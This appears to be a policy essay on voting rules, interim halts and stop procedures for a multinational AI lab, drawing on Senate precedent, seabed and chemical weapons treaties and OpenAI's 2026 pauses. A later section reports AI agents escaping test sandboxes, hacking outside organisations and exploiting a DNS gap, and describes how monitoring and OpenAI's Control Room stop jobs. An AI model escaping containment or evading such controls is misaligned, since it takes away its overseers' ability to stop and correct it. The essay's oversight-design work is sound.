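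The waivers didn't look like rules. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government and advises Congress, had decided that a similar waiver was an order, meaning a decision about one party's case. GAO added that even if the waiver were a rule, the Act would exclude it, because it applied only to California and the Act doesn't cover rules aimed at a single party. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had also said in its notices that the three new waivers weren't rules under the Act. In February 2025, after the change of president, EPA sent them to Congress as rules anyway.

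GAO's *Observations Regarding the Environmental Protection Agency's Submission of Notices of Decision* (2025) said that its earlier reasoning still applied and that the agency had not explained the discrepancy. The White House budget office answered in a letter (OMB, 2025) that the Act gives GAO no power to decide what a rule is. The parliamentarian heard arguments from both parties and advised that the repeals did not qualify for the easier vote.

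John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had compared overruling the parliamentarian to killing the filibuster, the practice that makes most bills need 60 votes, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Republicans Whittle Away Filibuster Protections*. To avoid overruling the parliamentarian, he asked the Senate on 21 May, during debate on an unrelated repeal about hydrogen vehicles, to agree that senators could raise points of order (objections that something breaks the rules) under the Act. He then raised one about which repeals qualified for the easier vote. The presiding officer, Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican who supported the repeal, declined to rule on either question and put both to the Senate. Reynolds, in *The Senate's Recent Actions on the Congressional Review Act*, reads the result as letting Congress accept an agency's word that an action is a rule.

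The Congressional Record (2025) gives the votes of 21 May, and NOTUS's *Senate Overturns California's Electric Vehicle Mandate in Defiance of Parliamentarian* gives the final one:

| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| May senators raise points of order under the Act? | 51 | 46 |
| Do repeals that meet the Act's requirements, or that target actions GAO has called rules, get the easier vote? | 51 | 46 |
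| Take up the repeal of the clean-car waiver | 51 | 46 |
| Repeal the waiver (22 May) | 51 | 44 |

Thune (2025) had set out the Republican case in a speech the day before. He argued that the agency had submitted the waivers as rules, which was all Congress had ever needed, and that they were also rules in substance because California's market is so large that its standards affect the whole country. He said GAO had never before declared that something an agency submitted as a rule wasn't one, and that the Senate would be handing its own decisions to an auditor if it deferred to GAO. He also pointed out that 35 House Democrats had voted for the repeal.

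Democrats replied that the Act expressly waives all points of order against a repeal, so the first vote contradicted the law. Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island argued that Republicans could have amended the Act, negotiated with California, or withdrawn the waivers through the EPA, but each would have forced them to deal with opponents or defend their facts in court. He warned that leases, permits and licences would be next. Schiff noted in *Congress' Deference to GAO on the Congressional Review Act* that Republicans had themselves asked GAO for opinions under the Act more than a dozen times in recent years.

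The parties also disagreed about whether the question was new, which matters because the chair usually puts a question to the Senate only when no precedent covers it. Thune compared the question to an earlier dispute over war powers that the chair had left to senators. Padilla (2025), in *Recap and Implications of Senate Republicans Going Nuclear on the CRA*, answered that the parliamentarian had declined to decide the earlier case because it depended on whether "hostilities" existed, but had given an answer on the waivers.

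The Republicans had a fair point about GAO, whose role under the Act comes more from habit than from the text. Their argument about the definition is much weaker. If anything an agency submits as a rule becomes one, the Act's exclusions have no effect, and the side that wants the easier vote can choose the label. Bypassing the parliamentarian mainly let senators avoid saying that they were overruling her. It gained the Senate majority no votes, since a simple majority could probably have overruled her directly.

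None of this broke the Byrd rule's 60-vote requirement, which covers only budget bills, but the same manoeuvre might work against it. The Senate decides a point of order by simple majority if the chair submits it to a vote, but needs 60 votes to overturn the chair's own ruling on the budget. Padilla and the Eno Center for Transportation both warned of this in 2025. To prevent it, a joint lab's treaty could apply the override threshold to any vote that would change how the lab treats an activity, whether members call it an appeal, an interpretation or a point of order. The treaty should also bar the chair from referring a question to the council after the technical body has answered it.

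The Senate soon extended the new precedent beyond California. In April 2026 Republicans moved to repeal an order that protected federal land in Minnesota. Senator Tina Smith objected that the order wasn't a rule and that no administration had ever submitted one like it as a rule. The Senate set aside her objection by 51 votes to 48 (Congressional Record, 2026) and passed the repeal the next day by 50 to 49 (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2026).

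Two months later, President Trump called for the parliamentarian's dismissal to help pass an elections bill. Thune resisted and said the bill lacked the votes (Penley, 2026, *Thune pushes back on Trump's call to fire Senate parliamentarian*). A joint lab's members could put the same pressure on its experts, so dismissing an expert over a ruling should take at least as many votes as overturning the ruling.

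## Applying the stricter rule when classification is disputed

A technical body needs time to rule, an appeal takes longer, and a body with empty seats may never rule. Until there is a ruling, the lab needs to know how many votes a disputed activity requires. Several treaties provide that if members disagree about which majority a question needs, the higher one applies unless members decide otherwise by that same majority. A joint lab could adopt this idea but would need different wording, because its halt vote has a low threshold on purpose.

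### The seabed and chemical weapons treaties

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority to control mining on the deep seabed. All member states sit in its Assembly. Under the current text of Article 159, in the Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI* (2025), the Assembly decides questions of procedure by simple majority. Questions of substance need two thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of those taking part in the session. If members disagree about whether a question is one of substance, Article 159(8) requires the Assembly to treat it as one unless the majority required for questions of substance decides otherwise, so *c* equals *D* in the notation used earlier.

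Article 161(8) had to cover more cases because the Council originally had four voting rules: a simple majority for procedure, two thirds or three quarters for listed questions of substance, and consensus for a few others. A disputed question falls under whichever rule requires "the higher or highest majority or consensus". Consensus means that no member formally objects, so if a question might belong in that category, a single member can keep it there.

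The Convention's drafters also avoided some familiar disputes by stating in the text how certain decisions are classified. Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, notes that creating subsidiary bodies and requesting advisory opinions usually count as procedural, but that the Convention treats both as questions of substance. A dispute like the one over the Laos subcommittee in 1959 would be hard to start in the seabed Council.

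Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention has similar clauses for two bodies of the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the treaty. The Conference, which includes all member states, decides matters of substance by two thirds of members present and voting, after the chair has spent 24 hours seeking consensus. The 41-member Executive Council needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes. In both bodies, a disputed question counts as substance unless the majority required for substance decides otherwise. An abstention therefore helps to keep this default in place in the Executive Council, but not in the Conference.

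Two votes on Syria show how much counting abstentions can matter. In April 2021 the Conference decided to sanction Syria by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* (2021). The supporters had 85% of the votes cast but only 64% of the 136 states that took part, so they would have lost if abstentions had counted. A 2018 decision to create a team to identify the users of chemical weapons would also have failed, because only 82 of the 133 states that took part supported it. A joint lab that requires 67% to lift a default should specify whether abstentions count toward the total.

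### The 1994 changes and the missing test case

After developed countries objected to parts of the 1982 seabed regime, a 1994 agreement abolished the Council's separate categories for two-thirds and three-quarters votes. Most questions of substance now need two thirds of the members voting, and a majority in any one of four chambers can block them. Three chambers consist of four states each: large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters. The developing countries on the Council form the fourth. Three investor states can therefore defeat a proposal that the other 33 members support.

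The clause on disputed questions survived, but it still refers to the abolished categories. It probably now requires two thirds with no chamber opposed, since the two texts count as a single instrument and the 1994 agreement prevails if they conflict. If two thirds alone were enough, twenty-four states could call a question procedural over the objections of all four investors and then pass it by simple majority, so the chambers' power to block decisions would protect nobody. A lab's treaty could avoid this ambiguity by referring to "the majority that the activity would need" instead of a paragraph number.

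Nobody seems to have invoked any of these clauses. The seabed Assembly came closest in July 2023, when members disagreed over two extra agenda items, one of them a policy on protecting the marine environment. Its president warned that without an agreed agenda the Assembly could not adopt any of the session's work, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023). The authority's legal counsel advised that members could adopt the main agenda separately from the extra items. Brazil and Chile said this was open to interpretation, and delegates compromised on the last afternoon. The Bulletin's account records no request for a vote on which majority applied.

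A year later Chile withdrew the environmental proposal. Its representative believed that most states supported it, but the Assembly decides by consensus, as The Star's *Opponents of deep sea mining suffer major setback* (2024) reported. The Assembly again failed to agree in 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–25 July 2025* (2025). If Chile had only a simple majority, the clause would have stopped it from passing the policy as a procedural matter, though there is no sign that anyone considered trying this.

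The chemical weapons treaty is slightly better evidence, because its members have voted on contested questions repeatedly since 2018, apparently without disputing which majority was required. The clause may have discouraged such disputes, or there may have been no plausible way to call sanctions on Syria a matter of procedure.

### How "the higher majority" can weaken a halt

Requiring a higher majority isn't always more cautious. The seabed Council can issue an emergency order suspending a company's mining operations to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. Under the original treaty (United Nations, 1982), this order required three quarters of the votes and lapsed after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus, so one objecting member could end the suspension. Since 1994, an order has required two thirds of the votes, and three investor states can block it.

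The rules for approving mining are similarly biased. Wolfrum explains that a plan recommended by the authority's expert commission goes ahead after 60 days unless two thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, rejects it. In a dispute over how many votes it takes to reject a plan or suspend work, requiring the higher majority would favour mining.

In a joint lab, the same wording could disable the halt vote. Suppose A, C, D, E and F approve the use of an unreleased model for experiments with 80 votes. Two months later the model fails a safety test, and C joins B in moving to withdraw the permission. They have 35 votes, one more than a halt requires. A replies that undoing a deployment decision takes the same majority as making one. This argument is respectable, since the UN General Assembly needs two thirds to reconsider a proposal within the same session. If the higher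 majority applies in case of doubt, B and C need 67 votes to withdraw the permission, and they also need 67 to establish that their motion is a halt motion.

The *stricter rule* avoids this, because it is the rule under which an activity stays stopped unless more votes support it:

| Disputed question | Votes it might need | Under "the higher majority" | Under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
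| Can the model run experiments? | 51 or 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Can staff use a saved copy of a halted model? | 51 or 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Should the lab cut a project's computing budget by 90%? | 34 or 51 | 51 | 34 |
| Should the council withdraw a permission it granted? | 34 or 67 | 67 | 34 |

### A clause that works in both directions

A treaty could put this into five short paragraphs:

1. If members dispute which voting rule governs an activity, the activity needs the largest majority that any arguable classification would require.
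2. If members dispute which voting rule governs a motion to stop or restrict an activity, the motion needs the smallest majority that any arguable classification would require.
3. Ending a halt, making an exception to a halt or removing a safeguard counts as an activity under paragraph 1.
4. If a motion would stop one activity and allow another, the council votes on the two parts separately.
5. Paragraphs 1 and 2 apply until the technical body rules on the dispute, or until members holding at least 67% of all votes choose another classification.

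The clause relies mainly on the terms "largest majority" and "smallest majority", which also keep it usable if the members later add a voting category or change a threshold. The seabed clause was less adaptable to such changes.

Whether a vote is on an activity or on "a motion to stop or restrict" one should depend on what happens if the vote fails. If the experiments continue after a failed vote, it was a vote to stop them, whatever its title. "Restrict" covers the 90% budget cut, which would end most projects without formally halting them. It might also cover a routine 5% cut, which would let a third of the council rewrite the lab's budget. The treaty could prevent this by stating that a cut of less than, say, a quarter of a project's approved computing time is always an ordinary decision.

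Paragraph 3 is needed because it's easy to phrase a permission as a suspension. A could move to "suspend" the requirement that a person approve every large job the model starts. If that counted as a restriction, A could pass it alone with 40 votes. Paragraph 4 deals with mixed motions, such as one to stop the experiments and hand the model to A's defence ministry. Under it, B and C can stop the experiments with 35 votes, but the transfer still needs 67.

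The 67% threshold in paragraph 5 has to apply in both directions, or A, D, E and F could use their combined 65 votes to reclassify every halt that B and C proposed. The threshold is a share of all votes, not just those cast, so members can't lift the default at a poorly attended meeting.

Seven of the technical body's nine experts must agree before it calls an activity ordinary. Because the body can also end the default, the same requirement should apply when it decides that a motion to stop something isn't a halt.

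The clause is based on the assumption that wrongly stopping an activity is safer than wrongly letting it proceed. This is false for some work, such as repairing a security flaw, so the clause also needs an exception for protective acts.

### When a strict default is worth its cost

A strict default will sometimes delay harmless work. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the activity is to belong under the stricter rule and on the cost of each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability that it belongs there, *L* the loss from wrongly letting it run, and *K* the cost of wrongly stopping it. Letting it run has an expected cost of *pL*. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*K*. Stopping is cheaper if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*K*, which rearranges to:

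*p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*)

Suppose that stopping the experiments wastes $200,000 of staff and computing time per working day and that a dispute lasts 15 working days, so *K* is $3 million. Suppose also that, if the experiments are a deployment, running them without the deployment vote adds a 1% chance of an incident costing $6 billion, such as the theft of the model's weights, so *L* is $60 million. The strict default then has the lower expected cost if *p* is above 3/63, or about 4.8%. At a *p* of 10%, running the experiments has an expected cost of $6 million, and stopping them has an expected cost of $2.7 million.

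Changing the assumptions changes the answer a lot:

| Case | *K* ($ million) | *L* ($ million) | Stop if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 3 | 60 | 4.8% |
| The dispute takes 60 working days | 12 | 60 | 16.7% |
| The added risk of an incident is 0.1% | 3 | 6 | 33.3% |
| Both of these changes | 12 | 6 | 66.7% |
| The added risk of an incident is 10% | 3 | 600 | 0.5% |

The second row assumes that a longer dispute makes stopping more expensive but doesn't add to the risk of letting the work run. This is about right for a release of weights, where most of the damage occurs once outsiders have copies. For experiments that would run throughout the dispute, *L* also grows with time, so a slow technical body weakens the case for stopping them less.

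*L* should include only harm that the deployment vote would have prevented. If the council would have approved half of such experiments anyway, and those were no safer than the rest, *L* falls to $30 million and the break-even probability rises to 9.1%. *K* includes delays to safety research as well as idle chips, and it could include a less careful developer getting ahead of the lab.

Members won't agree on any of these figures. A pays for most of the computing time and will say that delay is expensive, whereas B may have a rival model at home and gain from it. Delegates would therefore use the formula poorly during a dispute. It is more useful to drafters, who can decide in advance which types of activity are risky enough for a strict default and which belong in the register as ordinary.

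The formula also supports the low threshold for disputed halt motions. Here *p* is the probability that the motion is a halt motion, *L* is the loss if dangerous work continues because B and C needed 51 or 67 votes to stop it, and *K* is the loss if they stop harmless work with 35. With the original figures, the council should treat their motion as a halt motion if there is even a 5% chance that it is one.

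However, if any disputed activity might contribute to a catastrophe costing trillions of dollars, *L* is so large that the break-even probability is close to zero, and the lab should stop almost everything. That conclusion depends on a guess about a very small probability, and members who want to stop the work can always guess higher. Requiring evidence about the particular activity reduces this problem but doesn't fully solve it.

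### Making the managers disclose what they know

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but it depends on what the lab's managers tell everyone else. The managers know which permissions the model has and which tests it failed. They gain nothing by sharing this if disputed work can continue as ordinary work, but they have a good reason to hand over the logs if the work needs 67 votes until someone shows that it is harmless.

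The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner made this argument about contracts in their 1989 article *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*. When a contract doesn't cover something, courts usually try to supply the term the parties would have chosen. Ayres and Gertner argued that the law should sometimes supply a term the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party has to raise the subject to get a different term and reveals information by doing so. They called such terms penalty defaults.

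Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill had stopped because of a broken crankshaft, and the carrier taking the shaft away to be replaced delivered it late. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. A miller who wants to be covered for lost profits has to tell the carrier beforehand how much depends on the delivery, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

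Suppose *p* is 10% on the public facts but would fall to 2% if the lab's managers disclosed logs showing that the model can't start large jobs on its own. Under a strict default, the managers will disclose them, because doing so could save up to $3 million in delay costs. Managers whose logs look worse will be less eager to disclose them, so the technical body can reasonably treat a failure to disclose as a bad sign.

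Eric Posner argued in 2006 that contract law contains no real penalty defaults, and that the standard examples have other explanations. Even if he is right about contracts, the lab's managers still seem to have a clear incentive to disclose. But disclosure helps them only if it can change the outcome. If B and C oppose the experiments for strategic reasons, log files won't change their votes. The managers need a technical body that can end the default based on the evidence.

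The default also gives the managers a reason to keep members from noticing the activity, since members can't dispute work they don't know about. It does little to make B and C explain themselves, because the low threshold for halt motions already favours them.

### How much doubt is enough

The seabed and chemical weapons clauses apply whenever "the issue arises", so one delegate's objection seems to be enough. The EU's medicines directive, Directive 2001/83, has a similar rule with a much higher bar. Some products, such as herbal capsules, could be medicines or food supplements. Under Article 2(2), added in 2004, medicines law applies in cases of doubt if a product may fit both definitions. The company then needs an authorisation before it can sell the product, which is far more demanding than the usual requirements for food.

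The German company Hecht-Pharma sold capsules of fermented red rice as a food supplement. The rice contained monacolin K, which is chemically the same as the cholesterol drug lovastatin, though the recommended dose supplied much less of it than a prescription would. The German authorities banned the capsules as an unauthorised medicine. In January 2009 the European Court of Justice held that the EU medicines directive applies to a product only if science has established that it works as a medicine, and not merely because nobody can rule this out.

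The *Hecht-Pharma* judgment limits the rule mostly to products that meet both definitions. Medicines law prevails if a product is shown to be a medicine and also fits the definition of a food, but the rule doesn't help the regulator when nobody knows whether the product works as a medicine. This limit is defensible for food supplements, because food safety law still covers a product that falls outside medicines law, which keeps *L* fairly low. A looser test could also have forced the makers of many harmless products to seek authorisation.

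A joint lab should set a lower bar for applying the stricter rule. An activity that avoids the deployment vote may face no other outside check, and the managers hold most of the evidence. If B had to prove that the experiments were a deployment before the default applied, the managers could win the dispute by not running the tests that might show it. B should still have to offer more than a bare objection.

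The draft clause uses "arguable" for something in between. The treaty could define a classification as arguable if a member names the definition it relies on and states facts that would satisfy it, and the lab's records don't disprove those facts. B's claim that the model can start jobs without approval would qualify until the managers produced permission settings showing otherwise. A claim that the experiments "might be dangerous" would not qualify, because it names no definition and states no facts that would satisfy one.

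Dismissing a dispute as unarguable under that test has the same effect as ruling that the activity is ordinary, so it should also require the votes of seven of the nine experts. If dismissal were easier, anyone who wanted an activity treated as ordinary would seek a dismissal instead of a ruling.

The MIRI draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. This presumption depends only on observable facts, so it applies without anyone having to establish that the classification is in doubt. An objection from a government is neither required nor enough to trigger it. A developer can avoid the presumption by applying for authorisation, which requires handing over its code and data, so the presumption works much like a penalty default.

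Scher and colleagues deal with uncertainty earlier, when they choose the limits. Because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and a limit set too high could be disastrous, they recommend erring on the low side. Their limit of 10²⁴ operations is lower than the training compute of some released models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴). They accept a large *K* for training runs that exceed the limit but are smaller than those models' runs, because they think *L* is enormous.

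A lab could adapt this to cover concealment. Any use of an unreleased model that is missing from the register and exceeds a fixed amount of computing time would count as a deployment, even if no member had disputed it. The managers could not argue afterwards that it was ordinary research. This would be harsh on an engineer who forgot to file an entry, so the presumption should determine only which vote the activity needs, not whether anyone committed misconduct.

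### Members who dispute everything

The main objection to a strict default is that any member could block any activity by disputing its classification. F, which has 5 votes, could raise the requirement for any experiment from 51 votes to 67 by filing an objection.

This is less serious than it sounds, because the other five members have 95 votes and can lift the default with 67. If they can't reach 67, members with at least 34 votes, including F, are opposed, abstaining or absent. If all of those members were opposed, they could halt the work anyway, so F gains extra power only when other members don't vote. For example, if A, D and E support the experiments with 60 votes and B and C abstain, F's objection blocks the experiments until the technical body rules, even though no other member opposes them.

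F can also waste a lot of time. If a full dispute takes 25 hours of staff and delegate time, as in the earlier example, forty objections a year would take 1,000 hours. Four filters would reduce this total, and the seabed treaty has a version of each.

The simplest option is a minimum share of votes. The 15 votes suggested for filing an appeal would also work here. Requiring 34 would make the default nearly useless, since members with that many votes can already call a halt. In the seabed Assembly, a fifth of the members can delay the first vote on a question of substance by up to five days. A quarter can make the Assembly ask a tribunal whether a proposal is lawful, and the vote is postponed until the tribunal answers. Organised minorities can reach such thresholds. By July 2026, 46 countries supported a pause or moratorium on deep-sea mining, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's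 *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). If all of them are members, that is slightly more than a quarter of the Assembly.

Requiring written reasons would make B and C share what they know, which the default alone doesn't do. Under the original seabed treaty, a Council member objecting to a recommended mining plan had 14 days to submit a specific written objection alleging that the plan broke a particular set of requirements. A lab could also require the objector to state what evidence would resolve its concern. A government with a real concern can usually name such evidence, but one that only wants delay will find the question awkward.

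A lapse date is riskier because if disputes expired after 20 working days, managers could win by answering the technical body's questions slowly. A dispute should lapse only if the members who opened it miss a deadline of their own, such as ten days to respond to new evidence. The original seabed rule on emergency orders shows the risk, since it combined a 30-day limit with a confirmation vote that a single member could defeat. If a lab lets its halts expire, renewing one should take no more than the 34 votes needed to impose it.

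Members should not be able to dispute the same activity twice on the same facts. The seabed Assembly's five-day delay, for example, can apply only once to any question. A lab needs to define "the same facts", because managers can relabel a project and opponents can find a trivial difference. It would be good enough to treat the facts as new only after a change that requires a new register entry, such as further training, new permissions or a higher compute limit. Without such a change, the earlier answer stands. If the managers have given the model access to a new system, B can dispute that access, but not the parts of the project the technical body has already ruled on.

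## What happens to the activity while the dispute is open

The stricter rule sets how many votes a disputed activity needs, but the vote may be weeks away, and the experiments may already be running when B objects. Someone has to decide what the machines do until the vote.

### Stop, continue, or continue with limits

If disputed work hasn't started, it can wait. If it is already running, the lab has three options:

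| Interim status | What happens to the experiments | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Engineers save the jobs' current state, shut them down and suspend the model's permissions | Acts that nobody can undo, such as a release of weights | Harmless work waits too |
| Continue with limits | Existing jobs keep running, with no new users or permissions | Long jobs that have run for weeks without trouble | The work may finish before the dispute does |
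| Continue | Nothing changes | Objections that the lab's records disprove | A later vote may come too late to matter |

Under the stricter rule, disputed work should normally stop. Letting it continue with limits can make the deployment vote pointless if the dispute drags on. The register entry in the earlier example allowed 20,000 GPU-hours over 90 days, or about 222 a day. At that pace, the work would use 23% of the total during a dispute of 15 working days (three weeks) and 93% during one of 60 working days. By then, the managers would have nearly finished the experiments without winning a vote.

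The limits should therefore include a compute cap for the whole dispute, such as a tenth of the compute remaining in the entry. They should also rule out further training and keep the results away from the team building the next model. Some information will still reach that team, because researchers who have read a result can't forget it.

Allowing the activity to continue while the dispute is open works like a temporary ruling that it is ordinary, so it should need the same approval from seven of the nine experts. But one responsible official should be able to impose limits on unrestricted work immediately.

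### Who can order a stop

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any technical employee could stop a training run, and senior staff would take turns as the contact who carries out the order. The contact would stay away from the model in case it had become persuasive enough to manipulate them. The president's orders would also go through the contact, because the data centre would be cut off from outside networks and so couldn't have a remote switch.

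Letting staff stop work has precedents in industry. Toyota's production workers can pull a cord to stop the line, and many construction and manufacturing firms let employees refuse dangerous work. A mistaken stop could do more harm at a joint lab than at a car plant, where it loses a few minutes of production, and a member government might arrange a stop as sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would reduce that risk.

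A joint lab could use a ladder like this one, with times that are only a starting point:

| Who orders the stop | What it covers | Who reviews it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Any technical staff member | One job | The duty officer, within an hour |
| Duty officer | One project | The lab's director, within 24 hours |
| Director | Any work in the lab | The council, within ten days |
| Members with 34 votes | Whatever the halt motion names | Nobody, but 67 votes can lift it |

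The treaty must also say what happens if a reviewer misses the deadline. If the pause lapses at the deadline, a director who wants to please A can restart the experiments by doing nothing for a day. It would be safer to keep the pause in force until the reviewer signs a decision to lift it and gives written reasons, which the reviewer can do at any time if the stop was a mistake.

At the council stage, 34 votes should be enough to keep the director's order in force, since members with that many votes could call a halt themselves. If the council fails to meet, the order should stand.

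Short deadlines are risky because engineers under pressure to restart a run may rush a fix. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty attempts to patch a model's bad behaviour can reinforce it, and may teach the model to deceive. The hour should be for deciding whether the concern is credible, and nobody should be expected to resolve it in that time.

Reviewers also need to hear about the stop quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system that American agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. A joint lab should alert all its members at the same time, because a government that heard first could use the head start to move staff or equipment.

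### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has no council of governments, but it stopped parts of its own work at least four times in 2026. In July its models escaped from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The pauses differed a lot in scope:

| Pause | What stopped | What followed |
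|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | OpenAI used the failures it had seen to design new tests |
| July, after the Hugging Face attack | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | A restricted way to run code returned fairly quickly, and each type of job then needed separate clearance |
| Two weeks from late July | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the newest models intended for release | The largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August |
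| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | OpenAI added two independent barriers to its network |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports the access pause and the kinds of failure that tests before internal use had missed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the next two pauses. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) dates the two-week pause to late July.

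The August announcement doesn't name the person or body that ordered those pauses. Under OpenAI's internal safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders normally recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outsiders can't tell whether the advisers asked for the pauses or the leadership chose them. A joint lab's members would need to know, so each order should include the issuer's name and the time it was issued.

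OpenAI also had to choose an interim status for a model whose classification was uncertain. By 7 August it had decided that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the policy's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. The policy had committed the company to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI let some of Astra's training and testing continue under its strictest security requirements, and kept many other jobs paused until they could meet those requirements. In effect, it applied the stricter category while the evidence was still preliminary, then continued with limits. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the policy at the time, which a joint lab's managers shouldn't be free to do.

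The same article reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. If that view were reliable, it would be a good reason to avoid interim stops. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that by late September Anthropic had admitted that its agents had also escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

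### From an alert to a stopped machine

Under OpenAI's August rules, monitoring software alerts the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. As under the stricter rule, the people who want to continue carry the burden of proof.

The rule didn't work well the following month. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the controls on DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and TechSpot reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If this was a highest-priority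 alert, the teams missed their deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central system that tracks research jobs and can cut off a model's output. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how it works. Monitoring models inspect the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request.

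Stopping the activity takes at most 35 seconds, a delay that occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one again. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that model output also stops if the system itself goes down. With the same alert and a working stop, the September run could have ended in under 20 minutes.

The 35 seconds start at the decision to intervene, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem or argue about it. Refusing further output may not end programs the model has already started, so a joint lab would need to stop those separately. It would also need to guard the control system closely, because a member that could take it offline could halt the whole lab without a vote.

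### Using the sandbox as an interim limit

OpenAI's staged release process suggests a practical meaning for "continue with limits". *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) separates research, staff use and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, it needs a safety review of its behaviour and the safeguards around it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and the board's committee oversees them.

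During research, the model stays in a sandbox without internet access. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing this access, staff test whether the model evades security restrictions, and replay records of past programming work to see how it behaves.

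If members of a joint lab dispute the experiments, the engineers could move the model back into a sandbox until the technical body rules. This would prevent much of the immediate harm, such as theft through an outside connection, and let some work continue, but it wouldn't settle the classification. OpenAI's research stage can include very large projects, and the company's example is 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem. A similar team working on the lab's next model could speed up research enormously without leaving the sandbox, and B would have good reason to call that a deployment.

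Before restarting a stopped activity, a lab should require more than engineers' promise that they have fixed the fault. Kahn reports that OpenAI made ending its September pause conditional on proof that it had closed the gap and on further red-teaming (simulated attacks on the system). It also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead. Days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now.

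### Thirty days and twelve hours

Some treaties let an official act at once and require political approval later. In MIRI's draft, the technical body's director-general can change certain limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council must approve the change. This power is useful because the compute limits that Scher and colleagues propose would become less effective as algorithms improve, perhaps before the council had agreed on new ones.

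Either the United States or China could refuse that approval. This is a useful check if the director-general has loosened a limit. But if the director-general has tightened one because a training run looks dangerous, the country responsible for the run may have to wait only a month.

A joint lab should require fewer votes to keep a tighter limit than to keep a looser one. If the director cuts the compute allowed for the experiments, B and C should be able to keep the cut in force with their 35 votes. If the director raises the limit instead, the increase should expire after 30 days unless members with 67 votes extend it, which A, D, E and F can't do on their own.

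Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. Any member country can request such an inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a site in another member's territory. Article IX gives the Council 12 hours after it receives the request to stop the inspection, and this takes the votes of three quarters of all Council members, or 31 of 41. They can do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. Neither the government that made the request nor the one facing inspection takes part in the decision.

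Governments have apparently never used the procedure, so nobody knows whether it would work under pressure. The rule still suits a joint lab, because looking at evidence does less damage than stopping the work or letting it continue. When B disputes the experiments, the technical body could get access to the logs after 12 hours unless members with 75 votes object, and the experiments' supporters have only 65, too few to block access on their own.

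The Convention also protects evidence while governments argue about access. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the host must begin recording the vehicles that leave the site, even if the two sides haven't agreed on its boundary. The equivalent in a lab would be to lock the job logs and permission records as soon as a member opens a dispute. The lock should apply whatever the activity's interim status, because the managers could otherwise change the settings before the experts saw them.

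### Rulings under appeal

The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization rules on disputes under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation. If a government appeals a ruling on whether an airline is complying with the treaty, Article 86 keeps the ruling in force during the appeal unless the Council decides otherwise. An appeal against any other Council decision suspends that decision.

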